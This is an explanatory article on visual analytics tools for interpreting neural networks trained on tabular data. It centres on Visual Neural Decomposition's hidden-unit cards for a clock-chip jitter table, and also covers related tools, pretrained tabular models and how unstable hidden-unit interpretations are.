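# Visual analytics tools for explaining neural networks trained on tabular data, and where they mislead

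## What does a tool show an analyst about a trained network?

In visual analytics, a person analyzes computed results through linked, interactive displays. In machine learning, the term covers software that charts a trained model to show what it has learned. Some of these tools explain neural networks trained on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as loan records, survey answers or measurements of computer chips. Many of their users are domain analysts, who know the subject of the data but may have no training in machine learning. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) classifies 542 published visualization techniques for AI models of all kinds, 424 of which are intended for practitioners or domain experts. A recurring misreading is to take a pattern in one part of the data for a pattern in all of it.

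### An engineer's table and a small network

*Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (Knittel, Lalama and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which an engineer tests a clock chip, using data from a vendor of automatic test equipment. The table has 2,049 rows of test measurements and 43 columns. One column, JTotal, records jitter, which is unwanted variation in the timing of the clock signal. About 18% of the rows, some 370, have jitter above the acceptable limit, and the engineer wants to know which conditions cause it. JTotal is the target, the column the model has to predict. The other 42 columns are the inputs, often called features.

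Faults are hard to find because the variables can combine in so many ways. Forty-two inputs make 861 pairs and 11,480 triples. According to the engineer whom Knittel and colleagues consulted, a fault often involves fewer than half a dozen variables. But nobody knows in advance which ones, and a single table may hold several unrelated faults, some confined to a small fraction of the rows. Engineers had been comparing two columns at a time in grids of scatter plots, which is slow and can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are met at once.

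A neural network takes in all 42 inputs together. The simplest useful kind has one layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. For unit i this is

hᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₘxₘ + bᵢ)

where x₁ to xₘ are the input values in one row, the w's are the weights and bᵢ is the bias. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has the shape of a flattened S and turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. That number, hᵢ(x), is the activation of the unit for that row. The output is a weighted sum of the activations:

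ŷ(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₖhₖ(x)

Here ŷ is the predicted jitter. Most networks add one more constant at this point, but the chip network does not. Training adjusts all the w's, b's and v's in small steps until the predictions come close to the recorded values.

Suppose a hypothetical unit has two inputs, both scaled from 0 to 1. The temperature difference has weight 8, the carrier level has weight −6, and the bias is −3. A row with values 0.9 and 0.2 gives a sum of 7.2 − 1.2 − 3 = 3 and an activation of about 0.95. Raising the carrier level to 0.8 lowers the sum to −0.6 and the activation to about 0.35. The unit is therefore strongly active only when the temperature difference is large and the carrier level is low, which is the sort of joint condition the engineer is looking for. A plain linear regression cannot express this condition because a given change in one input always changes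 the prediction by the same amount, regardless of the other inputs.

Deep networks stack several such layers. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) explains that the units in each hidden layer take the previous layer's activations as inputs. So from the second layer on, a weight no longer corresponds to a column the engineer would recognise.

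### Reading the charts

A histogram divides the range of a column into intervals and draws a bar for each, with length proportional to the number of rows in that interval. Tools often split the bars by colour, for example red for rows with jitter above the limit and blue for the rest, so that the share of red in a bar shows the fault rate. A short bar that is entirely red may represent only six rows.

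A scatter plot draws each row as a point, placed by its values in two columns, and colour can show a third. It works well for relationships between two columns but poorly for relationships among three or more. For example, Knittel and colleagues built an artificial table of 27,000 rows with three inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1. The target was the smallest gap between any two inputs, so it peaked only when one input was 0, another was 0.5 and the third was 1. Scatter plots of every pair of inputs, coloured by the target, showed that the target is zero wherever two inputs are equal, but they did not reveal the groups of rows with a high target.

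A parallel coordinate plot gives each column its own vertical axis, side by side, and draws each row as a line that crosses every axis at the row's value. Where the lines between two adjacent axes are roughly level, high values in one column go with high values in the other; where the lines cross, high values go with low ones. Each extra column adds only one axis, whereas the number of plots in a scatter plot grid grows with the square of the number of columns. However, readers mostly see relations between adjacent axes, so much of what they notice depends on the order of the axes, and a couple of thousand overlapping lines merge into a band. *XplainAct* (2025) draws the case under study as a prominent red line tied to sliders for its values, and its ten nearest neighbours as thinner blue lines.

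The charts are linked, so when an analyst selects a few bars in one histogram, the same rows are highlighted in the others. A filter removes all other rows. Knittel and colleagues demonstrate this on an old dataset of cars, with horsepower as the target. Selecting the earliest model years and the higher weights left 27 cars, all with horsepower above the threshold. They made up roughly 10% of all the cars above it. An analyst needs both figures, because the first shows how reliably the condition picks out high-horsepower cars and the second shows how few of those cars it covers.

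Scatter plots are the most common of these charts in Chatzimparmpas's count, with 294 techniques against 174 for histograms and 73 for parallel coordinates. The scatter plot count includes projections, which reduce many columns to two computed coordinates so that similar rows land close together. Neither axis of a projection has to match a column in the table. *Model Literacy* (2026) names the understanding a reader needs in such a case, which covers how the model turned the data into the plotted values and how to interpret them. Readers need the same understanding for even the simplest bar chart of a network, since a bar may represent a count of rows, a prediction or an activation.

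### Explaining the model, or explaining the data

A fraud investigator at a bank that already runs a neural network needs to know why the network flagged a particular payment, especially when the network is wrong. The chip engineer uses a network only to find the conditions behind high jitter, and can discard it afterwards. Knittel and colleagues distinguish the engineer's purpose, which they call AIX (using AI to explain data), from the investigator's, which is XAI (explainable AI). Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) made a similar distinction when selecting papers for *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, a survey of tools that interpret models. One selection step, which discarded work that uses machine learning to analyse data or to solve older visualization problems, cut 555 papers to 180.

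The screens for the two purposes can look identical, but colour should show the network's prediction for the investigator and measured jitter for the engineer. The chip tool does use colour for measured jitter, and uses the network only to group the rows and order the inputs. The investigator also wants a faithful picture of the network's mistakes, while the engineer can tolerate some inaccurate predictions. If the network predicts badly run after run, however, Knittel and colleagues take that as a sign that the relationship between inputs and target is very subtle or doesn't exist.

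Readers run into trouble when they confuse the two purposes. "The network relies on this column" is a claim about a model, while "jitter was high when this column was high" is a claim about 2,049 rows that someone can check by counting. A claim that the next batch of chips will behave the same way goes beyond both, and Knittel and colleagues say that generalising from their displays requires separate statistical tests.

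### Local and global patterns

In the chip table, rows with a particular combination of two inputs almost always had jitter above the limit, and they accounted for about half of all high-jitter rows. A condition on one other input picked out 11 more extreme rows. These are local patterns, which hold for one row or for a subset of rows chosen by a filter, a cluster or the behaviour of a hidden unit. A global pattern holds over the whole data set, usually as an average. An engineer who reports that high jitter comes from those two inputs treats a local pattern as global and leaves the other half of the high-jitter rows unexplained.

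Papers use "local" and "global" differently. La Rosa and colleagues call a method local if it explains the model's decision on a single row, and global if it describes the model's behaviour over a wider range of inputs, often the whole data set. A chart of 300 rows out of 2,049 could therefore count as global in one paper and local in another, so an analyst cannot tell from the label alone how much of the data a pattern covers.

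Tools also let analysts move between the levels. Wang and colleagues describe top-down exploration, which starts from an overview and goes down to single cases, and bottom-up exploration, which starts from a few cases and extends what the user found there to the entire data set. Their example of bottom-up exploration is LSTMVis, a tool for networks that process text. The user defines a pattern on one sentence, and the tool searches the other sentences for matches. Without such a search, the user can only guess whether a finding from a few cases applies to the whole data set.

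### Hidden units, inputs and subsets

Some tools display a network's hidden units, which requires access to the inside of the network. ActiVis, a 2017 system covered in the survey by Wang and colleagues, shows a grid with subsets of the data down the side and units across the top. A darker circle in a cell means that the subset activates the unit more strongly. Visual Neural Decomposition, the method behind the chip example, gives each unit its own set of histograms. With either display, the analyst hopes to find that a unit has specialised in one recognisable kind of row.

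Other tools chart how the prediction depends on the inputs without showing the network's internals. For a single row, they give attributions, which are numbers for each input's share in the prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory, while LIME fits a simple linear model around the row and uses its weights as the attributions. *XplainAct* offers both and draws the SHAP values as a chain of bars from the average prediction to the prediction for the row. For the whole table, a partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one input takes each of its values in turn. An additive model, or GAM, is a sum of one curve per input, so a tool can draw the model's curves exactly.

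A tool can also start with the rows, select a subset and compare it with the rest. DECE, a 2020 system that Wang and colleagues describe, shows a large table of small histograms, with one line per subset and one column per input, and splits each histogram by the model's two possible predictions. A loan analyst could use it to compare the incomes of accepted and refused applicants within each subset. Such displays stay close to the data, but they are also where a reader can most easily mistake a local pattern for a global one, because each histogram leaves out every row outside its subset.

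### Where neural networks stand on tables

For years, the default model for tabular data was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. It was therefore reasonable to question training a neural network on a table. As late as 2025, Chatzimparmpas wrote that deep learning may not be particularly effective on tables with meaningful columns, compared with ensembles (combinations of many models).

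Pretrained tabular models have made that advice out of date. As the Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026) explain in *Seldon TFM family*, developers train a large network once, typically on artificial tables. Given a new table, the network reads the labelled rows as context and predicts the remaining rows in a single pass, with no training on that table and no tuning. The TabPFN family introduced this approach. Its first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 inputs, and the version described in *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs Team, 2026) supports a million rows and 6,000 inputs.

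TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets, rates models by Elo, the system used for chess players, with a default random forest (another ensemble of trees) fixed at 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 ratings, in which Google's pretrained TabFM scored 1,781 and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, scored 1,411 after tuning and ensembling. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the stronger model wins about nine comparisons in ten. By mid-November TabFM's successors had moved further ahead, and Neuralk-AI's Seldon ranked fourth at 1,904.

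Ordinary networks, trained from scratch on each table, have also caught up with boosted trees. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) compares a smaller set of 37 methods, so its ratings aren't directly comparable with those from the larger set. The tuned and ensembled networks RealMLP (1,558) and TabM (1,501) rate just above LightGBM (1,483) and CatBoost (1,468), another boosted-tree program, but the error ranges overlap. TabFM has the highest rating, at 1,883.

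The exceptions are large tables and grouped data. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 142 data sets. Pretrained models were significantly better than the rest on half of the data sets, at least level on another 20%, and clearly worse on 42 data sets. After the analysis allowed for other differences between the tables, two properties were linked to worse results for pretrained models: more than 100,000 training rows, and grouped data, where the model has to predict for a hospital or country that was absent from training. Several of the researchers also build TabPFN or its rival TabICL, so they had little incentive to exaggerate these limits. The Prior Labs Team report that TabPFN-3.5, itself a neural network, now ranks first overall on the same benchmark, but that tuned ordinary networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large tables.

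With 2,049 rows, the chip table is well within the range where pretrained models do best, at least if the engineer only wants to understand chips like those already tested. But such a model is very different from the small network with one hidden layer. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, which its makers fixed before seeing the engineer's table, and none of its weights belongs to a particular column. There is no obvious way to apply the unit-by-unit histograms from the chip example to it.

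Most other displays carry over because they don't use the network's internals. A partial dependence plot or a SHAP chart needs only the table and predictions for altered rows, which can come from a network or a boosted tree. Such displays are called model-agnostic, and experiments on human readers can therefore use trees or additive models to produce the same charts. Chatzimparmpas counts 395 model-agnostic techniques and 165 model-specific ones, with a few in both groups. The time needed to compute a chart does depend on the model. Among the ten best entries on TabArena, the Neuralk-AI Research Team found median times for 1,000 predictions that ranged from under 0.1 seconds to over 8. At those rates, a chart that needs 100,000 predictions would take less than ten seconds with the fastest model and more than thirteen minutes with the slowest.

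## How can hidden units be turned into pictures of the data?

The first tools that displayed hidden units simply drew the network.

### Drawings of the network

A Hinton diagram lays out a network's weights as a matrix, and a bond diagram draws the network with triangles whose sizes give the weights. *Opening the Black Box* (Tzeng and Ma, 2005) recounts that Craven and Shavlik surveyed both in 1992. Such drawings become unreadable for large networks. They can also mislead in small ones, because a large weight into a hidden unit has little effect if the weight from that unit to the output is close to zero. Garson's 1991 method multiplies the two weights along each path, but it uses absolute values, so the result doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

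Tzeng and Ma drew the network for rows that the user selects. Garson's products set the width of the lines, and the size of each hidden unit shows its share of the total hidden activation for the average of the selected rows. The sizes carried some information. In a network that located tissue boundaries in a head scan, removing four less important units cut the computation by 15% and changed the result by about 0.5%. But the size formula leaves out the output weight, so a unit that lowers the output can look as large as one that raises it. The average row can also be unlike any real row. If an input is 0 in half of the selected rows and 1 in the other half, the drawing describes a row with 0.5. Tzeng and Ma assumed that the selected rows would be similar, and coloured each input by its mean and spread so that a user could check.

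Tzeng and Ma's spam filter had 82 inputs, most of them words, and 100 hidden units, so the drawing had 8,200 lines between the two layers. The sizes of the inputs in the drawing were informative. "Free" and "need" were large, while "http" was smaller because it appeared in ordinary mail as well as in nearly all the spam. The rest of the drawing was so cluttered that they added a separate panel with only the inputs.

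Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), plotted each row as a point, placing rows with similar activations in a hidden layer close together. In photographs of house numbers, each digit formed two clusters, one for dark digits on light backgrounds and one for the reverse. Converting the photographs to outlines removed that difference and raised a plain network's accuracy by almost four percentage points. But clusters alone don't prove that a network has learned anything. In a test on handwritten digits, 84% of points' nearest neighbours were the same digit before the network was trained, compared with 98% afterward.

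Rauber and colleagues used only images, and a person can name a cluster of images by looking at a few of them. But a cluster of chips is a list of rows with 43 numbers each, so the tool also has to show which columns set those rows apart. *ActiVis* (2017) averages each unit's activation over subsets the analyst defined beforehand. Visual Neural Decomposition, which Knittel and colleagues presented at the IEEE VIS conference in October 2020, instead uses each hidden unit to pick out rows and then charts the columns of those rows.

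### A network designed for display

The method uses the small network from the chip example. Knittel and colleagues deliberately left out the output bias. With a bias of 0.7, for example, the network could predict high jitter while every hidden unit was close to zero, and no unit would explain the prediction. The tool also rescales the target to run from 0 to 1. A high prediction then requires at least one active unit with a positive output weight. The tool charts only the units with positive output weights, which Knittel and colleagues call positive nodes. Units with negative output weights lower the prediction. An analyst who wants to explain low values can flip the sign of the target first.

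The tool puts the inputs on the same 0–1 scale, first taking the logarithm of those it selects as suitable. It replaces each missing value with the column's minimum, so the network cannot distinguish a missing reading from the lowest one. It also codes a column of categories as a single column of numbers, which imposes an order the categories may not have. The analyst can avoid this by splitting the column into one yes/no column per category.

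### Why activation is not enough

The simplest way to pick out rows for a unit, taking those with high activation, fails because a positive unit can be strongly active on a row with a low prediction. Knittel and colleagues give the example of a target that peaks when its only input is 0.5 and is low at both ends. A sigmoid unit's activation can only rise or only fall as the input increases, so one unit cannot produce a peak. The network can, however, combine a positive unit that switches on before 0.5 with an inhibitor that switches on after it. The positive unit stays active up to 1, so a histogram of the rows that activate it would wrongly suggest that high inputs go with a high target.

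The tool therefore weights each row by the unit's contribution, which takes account of the other units:

cᵢ(x) = (1/Z) × hᵢ(x) × min(ŷ(x), vᵢhᵢ(x)) / Σ vⱼhⱼ(x)

The sum in the denominator runs over the positive units only. For a hypothetical network with output weights 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6, two rows might look like this:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of units 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.95 |
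| Activations times output weights | 0.72, 0.05, −0.03 | 0.72, 0.05, −0.57 |
| Prediction | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Contribution of unit 1 before scaling by Z | 0.84 | 0.23 |

In both rows, unit 1 has an activation of 0.9 and the positive units' weighted outputs add up to 0.77. In the first row, unit 1's weighted output of 0.72 is smaller than the prediction, so its contribution is 0.9 × 0.72/0.77, or 0.84. In the second row, the inhibitor lowers the prediction to 0.20, which is smaller than unit 1's weighted output, so the contribution falls to 0.9 × 0.20/0.77, or 0.23. A second positive unit with a large weighted output would also reduce unit 1's contribution, by increasing the denominator.

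Z rescales the result so that the rows that stimulate a unit most get a contribution of 1, so two units that each show a contribution of 1 may add different amounts to the predicted jitter. The rescaling can be large, as for unit 6 in the chip network, which has an average activation of 0.2% and an average contribution of 6.1%. This unit can change a prediction substantially, even though its average activation makes it look almost unused. Its output weight is 8.871, so an activation of only 0.1 adds 0.89 to a prediction on a 0–1 scale.

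Contribution depends on the predicted target, not the measured one. If the network predicts high jitter for a row whose measured jitter was low, the row still counts towards the units behind that prediction.

### Ranking the inputs

With 42 inputs, the analyst also needs to know which ones matter to a given unit. The size of the weight alone is a poor guide, since a large weight has little effect on an input that is nearly always close to zero. Knittel and colleagues multiply the absolute weight by an average value of the input. If the weight is positive, each row counts towards the average in proportion to the unit's contribution, because high values of the input help switch the unit on. If the weight is negative, each row counts in proportion to one minus the contribution, because high values help keep the unit off.

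The top-ranked input of unit 6 had a weight of −87.07 and an average value of 0.10, which gives a score of about 8.7. The next input had a weight of −7.77 and an average value of 0.49, for a score of about 3.8. The first weight is eleven times the second, but its score is only a little over twice as large. Tzeng and Ma had also adjusted weights for the input's mean. They describe dividing by the mean, but they reason that an input with small values needs a larger weight to have the same influence, which implies multiplying.

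The ranking depends on which end of a column counts as zero. Suppose an input has a weight of 5, and averages 0.9 when the unit contributes and 0.5 when it doesn't. Its score is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. If the engineer had recorded the same quantity as the margin left below a maximum, an equivalent network would have a weight of −5, and the score would be 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The order of the inputs is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but small differences in rank mean little.

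### A penalty for units that mix conditions

A network can predict well and still be hard to interpret. Knittel and colleagues give the example of a target that is high when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is high. One solution uses a positive unit that is active when A + B is fairly large, plus an inhibitor that is active only when both are high. The predictions are correct, but the positive unit covers two opposite conditions. Its histograms for A and B each have bars at both ends, and they would look the same if the unit covered every combination of high and low. A parallel coordinate plot would show the pattern as crossing lines if the axes for A and B were adjacent.

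To discourage such solutions, the training adds a penalty to the usual squared error. For one row, the quantity to minimise is

½(ŷ − y)² + ½β Σ aᵢhᵢ²

Here aᵢ is 1 if unit i is positive and the row's target is below the threshold, or if the unit is an inhibitor and the target is at or above it. Otherwise aᵢ is 0. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

In the first solution, the positive unit is active when A and B are both high, although the target is low there. With an activation near 1 and β = 0.5, that row adds a penalty of 0.25, half the loss from a prediction that is wrong by the full range. The alternative uses one unit for "A high, B low" and another for "B high, A low". A unit with weights 20 and −20 and a bias of −10 detects "A high, B low", because its sum is 10 when only A is high and −10 when both are high or both are low. This solution predicts equally well with almost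 no penalty, and each unit's histograms show one condition.

The threshold is part of the penalty, so moving it can change what the units learn in the next training run. The penalty also applies to the activation alone, not to the activation times the output weight, so training can reduce the penalty by making activations small and output weights large. This may be why unit 6 had such a low average activation.

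Knittel (2022), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Textual and Multivariate Data Combining Machine Learning and Visualization*, tested the penalty on an artificial table with 2,000 rows and ten inputs, six of them pure noise. The target was high when a was high and b low, or when b was high and a low. In a third case, which could apply only to the roughly one row in ten with c above 0.9, the target rose in line with d. Each setting had ten training runs. The table gives the number of runs in which the display revealed the third case:

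| Hidden units | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Without the penalty, adding units barely helped reveal the third case. The first two cases were easier. Networks with four or more units revealed both in every run, with or without the penalty. Networks with two units revealed each of them in only three of ten runs without the penalty, and in all ten with it.

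This is good evidence that the penalty works on this kind of table, though the score depends on judging whether the histograms are clear enough to interpret. In one failed run, a and b ranked correctly as important, but the bars made no sense. Knittel suggests up to 20 hidden units and a β between 0 and 2 for typical tables, and warns that a very high β stops the network from learning the target. The largest network in the test trained in about a second, so an analyst can quickly try several settings.

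### How to read a card

The tool gives each positive unit a card, a panel of histograms with a header. The histograms are ordered from the most important input to the least, and the tool hides inputs that score below 5% of the top input's score. Each input's weight and average value appear under its name. A positive weight means that higher values of the input make the unit more active. Knittel and colleagues note that an input does not necessarily have the same relationship with the target across the whole table.

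Red parts of a bar represent rows above the threshold and blue parts represent rows below it, but an analyst can switch to as many as ten shades to see how far above or below the rows are. The length of a bar is the sum of the contributions in that interval, not the number of rows. Suppose 13 rows fall into one interval. Three have high jitter and contributions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while ten have low jitter and contributions of 0.05 each. The red part has length 2.4 and the blue part 0.5, so the bar is 83% red even though only 23% of the rows have high jitter.

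Some of the red is therefore by design. Contribution is large only where the network predicts a high target, and the network learned from these same rows. A mostly red card confirms that the network fits the data where this unit contributes. The engineer can use the card to learn which input ranges those rows share.

The header has a red bar for the share of all high-target rows to which the unit contributes, and a blue bar for the share of low-target rows. Ideally the red bar is long and the blue one short. To put the most useful cards on top, the tool scores each unit by multiplying the number of high rows it covers by the logarithm of the total number of low rows divided by the number of low rows it covers. The chip table has about 370 high rows and 1,680 low ones. With natural logarithms, a unit that covered 180 high rows and 10 low ones would score about 922, while one that covered 300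 high rows and 800 low ones would score about 223.

A black-and-white strip shows how much a unit contributes to each high row. The tool draws each row as a thin vertical line, darker for a larger contribution, and groups the rows by the unit that contributes most to each. If two strips are dark in the same places, their units contribute heavily to the same rows.

Each histogram shows only one input, so the card also leads to a parallel coordinate plot with its axes in ranked order. At first, the plot shows only the rows to which the unit contributes. A slider fades in the others so that the analyst can compare the subset with the whole table. In the data on old cars, the histograms for one unit linked high horsepower to large engine displacement and short acceleration times. The plot showed that some cars with very large engines had only average acceleration times, which the separate histograms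 couldn't reveal.

The last step is the range filter, which counts the rows in the complete table that fall within the selected bars, above and below the threshold. This count doesn't use the network or the contributions. It is the analyst's best protection against the built-in redness of the cards, because it turns a claim about which ranges a unit responds to into a claim about the table that anyone can check.

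### Three cards and six peaks

Knittel and colleagues tested the whole method on the artificial table of 27,000 rows whose pairwise scatter plots had failed to show the groups of high rows. The target, the smallest gap between any two of the three inputs, is

y = min(|a − b|, |b − c|, |c − a|)

About 12% of the rows have a target above the threshold of 0.25, and only 0.8% are above 0.4. The cards for three hidden units each showed a combination of one low, one medium and one high input. On the first card, for example, the target was high when b was low, c was high and a was around 0.5. The test shows that a card can reveal a condition on three inputs that no plot of two inputs can.

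The paper describes these as the three patterns in the data, and Knittel repeats the number in the dissertation, but the function has six peaks. Swapping any two inputs leaves the smallest gap unchanged, so the target reaches its maximum of 0.5 at all six orderings of 0, 0.5 and 1. Three is correct only if one groups the orderings by which input (a, b or c) has the middle value. Each "pattern" then consists of two opposite conditions, because either of the other two inputs can be the low one.

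A single card cannot cleanly combine such a pair. The mirror image of the first card has b high, c low and a around 0.5. Halfway between the two peaks, all three inputs are 0.5 and the target is zero. A sigmoid unit that is active at both peaks must also be active at the halfway point, because its weighted sum there is the average of its sums at the peaks. The penalty discourages activity at that point.

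If the other two cards are as clean as the first, the three show half of the peaks. By symmetry, each ordering has an equal share of the high rows, so the three missing orderings contain about half of those rows, or more than 1,600. Other units in the same network may well have covered them, but the paper shows only three units and gives no coverage figures for this test. Someone who took the three cards for a complete list would conclude that b has to be low when a is in the middle, although a high b works just as well. The red bars and coverage strips would reveal the gap, so an analyst should check them before treating a set of cards as complete.

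### What the chip network showed

On the clock-chip table, units 6, 4 and 5 ranked highest. Their coverage strips were dark in mostly different places, so they covered largely separate groups of rows.

Unit 6 contributed mainly to rows with jitter around the limit. Examining it led to a combination of two inputs that accounted for about half of the high-jitter rows. One screen for this unit shows 137 filtered rows above the limit and only one below it. Those 137 are about 37% of the roughly 370 rows above the limit, so the screen and the text probably refer to different filters. Either filter would give the engineers a precise condition to investigate, though it would not cover all the faults.

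Unit 4 covered a few rows with extremely high jitter, including the 11 that meet a condition on the unit's top-ranked input. Charts of the whole table tend to hide groups this small, but having so few rows also makes this the finding that most needs new measurements.

The results for unit 5 were inconclusive. The range filter based on its card selected rows with above-average jitter, but the unit also contributed to several rows below the limit. Knittel and colleagues suggest that the chip may be unstable under these conditions, sometimes meeting the specification and sometimes not. It is also possible that a further condition, perhaps one that nobody measured, separates the good rows from the bad, or that the network predicts too much jitter for some of them. The threshold may also exaggerate the mixture. Like unit 6, unit 5 contributed mostly to rows with jitter around the limit, where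 a tiny difference turns a row from blue to red. Switching to the finer colour scale would show whether the blue rows are just below the limit or far below it. The engineers would have to repeat the test under the same conditions to tell an unstable chip from a missing variable.

A column that appears on none of the cards may still predict the target. If one column is enough to predict the target, the network gains little from a second one that carries the same information, and Knittel and colleagues expect their method to leave out such redundant columns.

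### Hidden units in later tools

The cards depend on a single hidden layer, in which every weight belongs to a named column. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) describes deeper networks in terms of the original columns. Its toolkit, Aletheia, works with ReLU units, which output the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off for a given row. For rows with the same on/off pattern, the network reduces to one linear formula.

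For example, a small network might have one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x − 0.2) and max(0, x − 0.6), with output weights 2 and −3. When x is below 0.2, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0.2 and 0.6, only the first is on, and the output is 2x − 0.4. Above 0.6, both are on, and the output is −x + 1.4. The same reasoning holds for any number of inputs and layers, so Aletheia divides the table into subsets, called activation regions, and gives an exact linear model for each. Each subset depends on all the units together, whereas each card in Visual Neural Decomposition depends on only one.

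Aletheia draws these models in a parallel coordinate plot, where each line represents the coefficients of one region, not a row of data. If nearly all the lines are well above zero on an input's axis, raising that input raises the prediction in almost every region. If there are lines on both sides of zero, the effect changes direction between regions.

The difficulty is the number of regions. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company, with 9,871 rows and 35 inputs. The network split the training data, just under 7,900 rows (80% of the total), into 7,423 regions, barely more than one row per region on average. Of these regions, 98.2% contained either a single row or only rows with the same outcome. The parallel coordinate plot leaves those regions out, so it can show the models for only about 130 of the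 7,423 regions.

The formulas describe the network exactly, but most of them give almost no information about borrowers. The network predicted reasonably well on new rows, with an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.80, compared with 0.83 in training. Sudjianto and colleagues regard the tiny regions as a sign of overfitting and propose merging them with larger neighbours.

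A region's linear model may work only within that region, even when the region contains many rows. In an artificial dataset of two concentric circles, one linear model had an AUC of 0.92 on the 60 rows in its own region but 0.50, no better than chance, on all the training rows.

*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026), one of two tools from 2026 that display hidden units mainly for teaching, animates the network drawing in a web browser. Users can load their own table, follow activations and weight changes during training, and hover over a unit to see its equation. In a study with 31 graduate students, NeuroViz had the highest average usability score of seven tools, 81 out of 100. TensorFlow Playground, an older teaching tool, came second with 78. The students rated usability, workload and trust after exploring freely, so the scores don't show whether they understood any network correctly.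 The equations are less helpful to an engineer than a card, because they describe the calculation without showing which rows activate the unit.

*KANLab* (Niehaus, Rawiel and Krumnack, 2026) displays a different type of network, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which has a learned curve on every connection and hidden units that only add up the results. In the first layer, each curve is a function of a single input, so a user can read it directly. KANLab puts a histogram of the incoming values above the curve and one of the outgoing values beside it to show where on the curve the data fall. Users can also switch off connections during training. In one demonstration, removing a curve from the path with the most variation increased the error. With further training, the error fell again as the variation on the remaining path grew. The examples have only two inputs, and Niehaus and colleagues report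 no user test.

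## Does a hidden unit stand for anything stable?

If the chip engineer trains the network again on the same 2,049 rows, the new network may predict jitter just as well but have no unit that resembles unit 6. Knittel and colleagues acknowledge that each run can give a slightly different result, and that several groupings of the rows can be equally valid, especially when the inputs depend on one another. Some of this variation would remain even if every run learned the same function, because many different sets of hidden units produce identical predictions.

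### Different units, identical predictions

The simplest change is to reorder the units. The output is a sum, so if units 4 and 6 swap places, along with all their weights, only the labels on the cards change. It is also possible to reverse a unit. For a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), and therefore

v × σ(z) = v − v × σ(−z)

So one can flip the signs of a unit's input weights, bias and output weight without changing any prediction, as long as one adds the old output weight, v, to the output bias. Suppose a unit with an output weight of 0.8 is active for hot chips. Its reversed version has an output weight of −0.8 and is active for cool ones. The reversed unit is an inhibitor, so Visual Neural Decomposition doesn't draw a card for it.

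Sussmann proved in 1992 that two networks with one layer of tanh units and no redundant units make identical predictions only if they differ just in the order of their units and in which units are reversed. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) explains this result in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. The tanh function is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1, so the same holds for sigmoid networks with an output bias. Six units can be ordered in 720 ways, and each can be reversed or not, so one network has 46,080 versions that make the same predictions.

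Redundant units allow infinitely many more sets of weights that compute the same function. For example, two copies of a unit with an output weight of 0.8 can replace it if their output weights add up to 0.8, such as 0.4 and 0.4, or 2 and −1.2. In the second case, one copy is a positive unit and the other is an inhibitor, although both are active on exactly the same rows.

Visual Neural Decomposition has no output bias to absorb the leftover v, so a single unit cannot simply switch sides. But two units can do so together if their leftovers cancel. Take a target that peaks when its only input, x, is 0.5. Two different networks can predict it:

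σ(20x − 6) − σ(20x − 14) = σ(14 − 20x) − σ(6 − 20x)

On the left, the positive unit switches on at about 0.3 and stays on up to 1, while on the right it is on from 0 to about 0.7. Someone who looked only at activations would conclude that the first unit responds to high values and the second to low ones. The tool's contribution measure does better because it follows the prediction in both networks and so produces the same histogram. But the weight under the column's name is still 20 on one card and −20 on the other.

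A spare unit can also replace the missing bias. If its input weights and bias are zero, its activation is 0.5 for every row, and an output weight of 1.6 adds 0.8 to every prediction. The training penalty makes this solution less likely, because the unit would be positive and half active on every low-jitter row.

All these networks give the same output for every possible input, which is more agreement than the engineer needs. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) points out that the range of equivalent networks can only be wider when they have to agree only on a finite sample. The range grows again if the predictions need only be about equally good, in which case the models form a Rashomon set.

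### Reversing a column changes the ranking

An input's score depends on which end of its column counts as zero, as the earlier example with a weight of 5 showed. The score can change by a larger factor when the input's average is high both where the unit contributes and where it doesn't. With a weight of 2 and averages of 0.9 where the unit contributes and 0.8 where it doesn't, the score is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If we replace the column with 1 minus itself, change the weight to −2 and add 2 to the unit's bias, every activation stays the same, but the score falls to 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4.

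This effect follows from Knittel and colleagues' published formula, though they don't discuss it. The two scores match only if the two averages add up to 1. Multiplying the weight by the difference between the averages would give the same score in either coding, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

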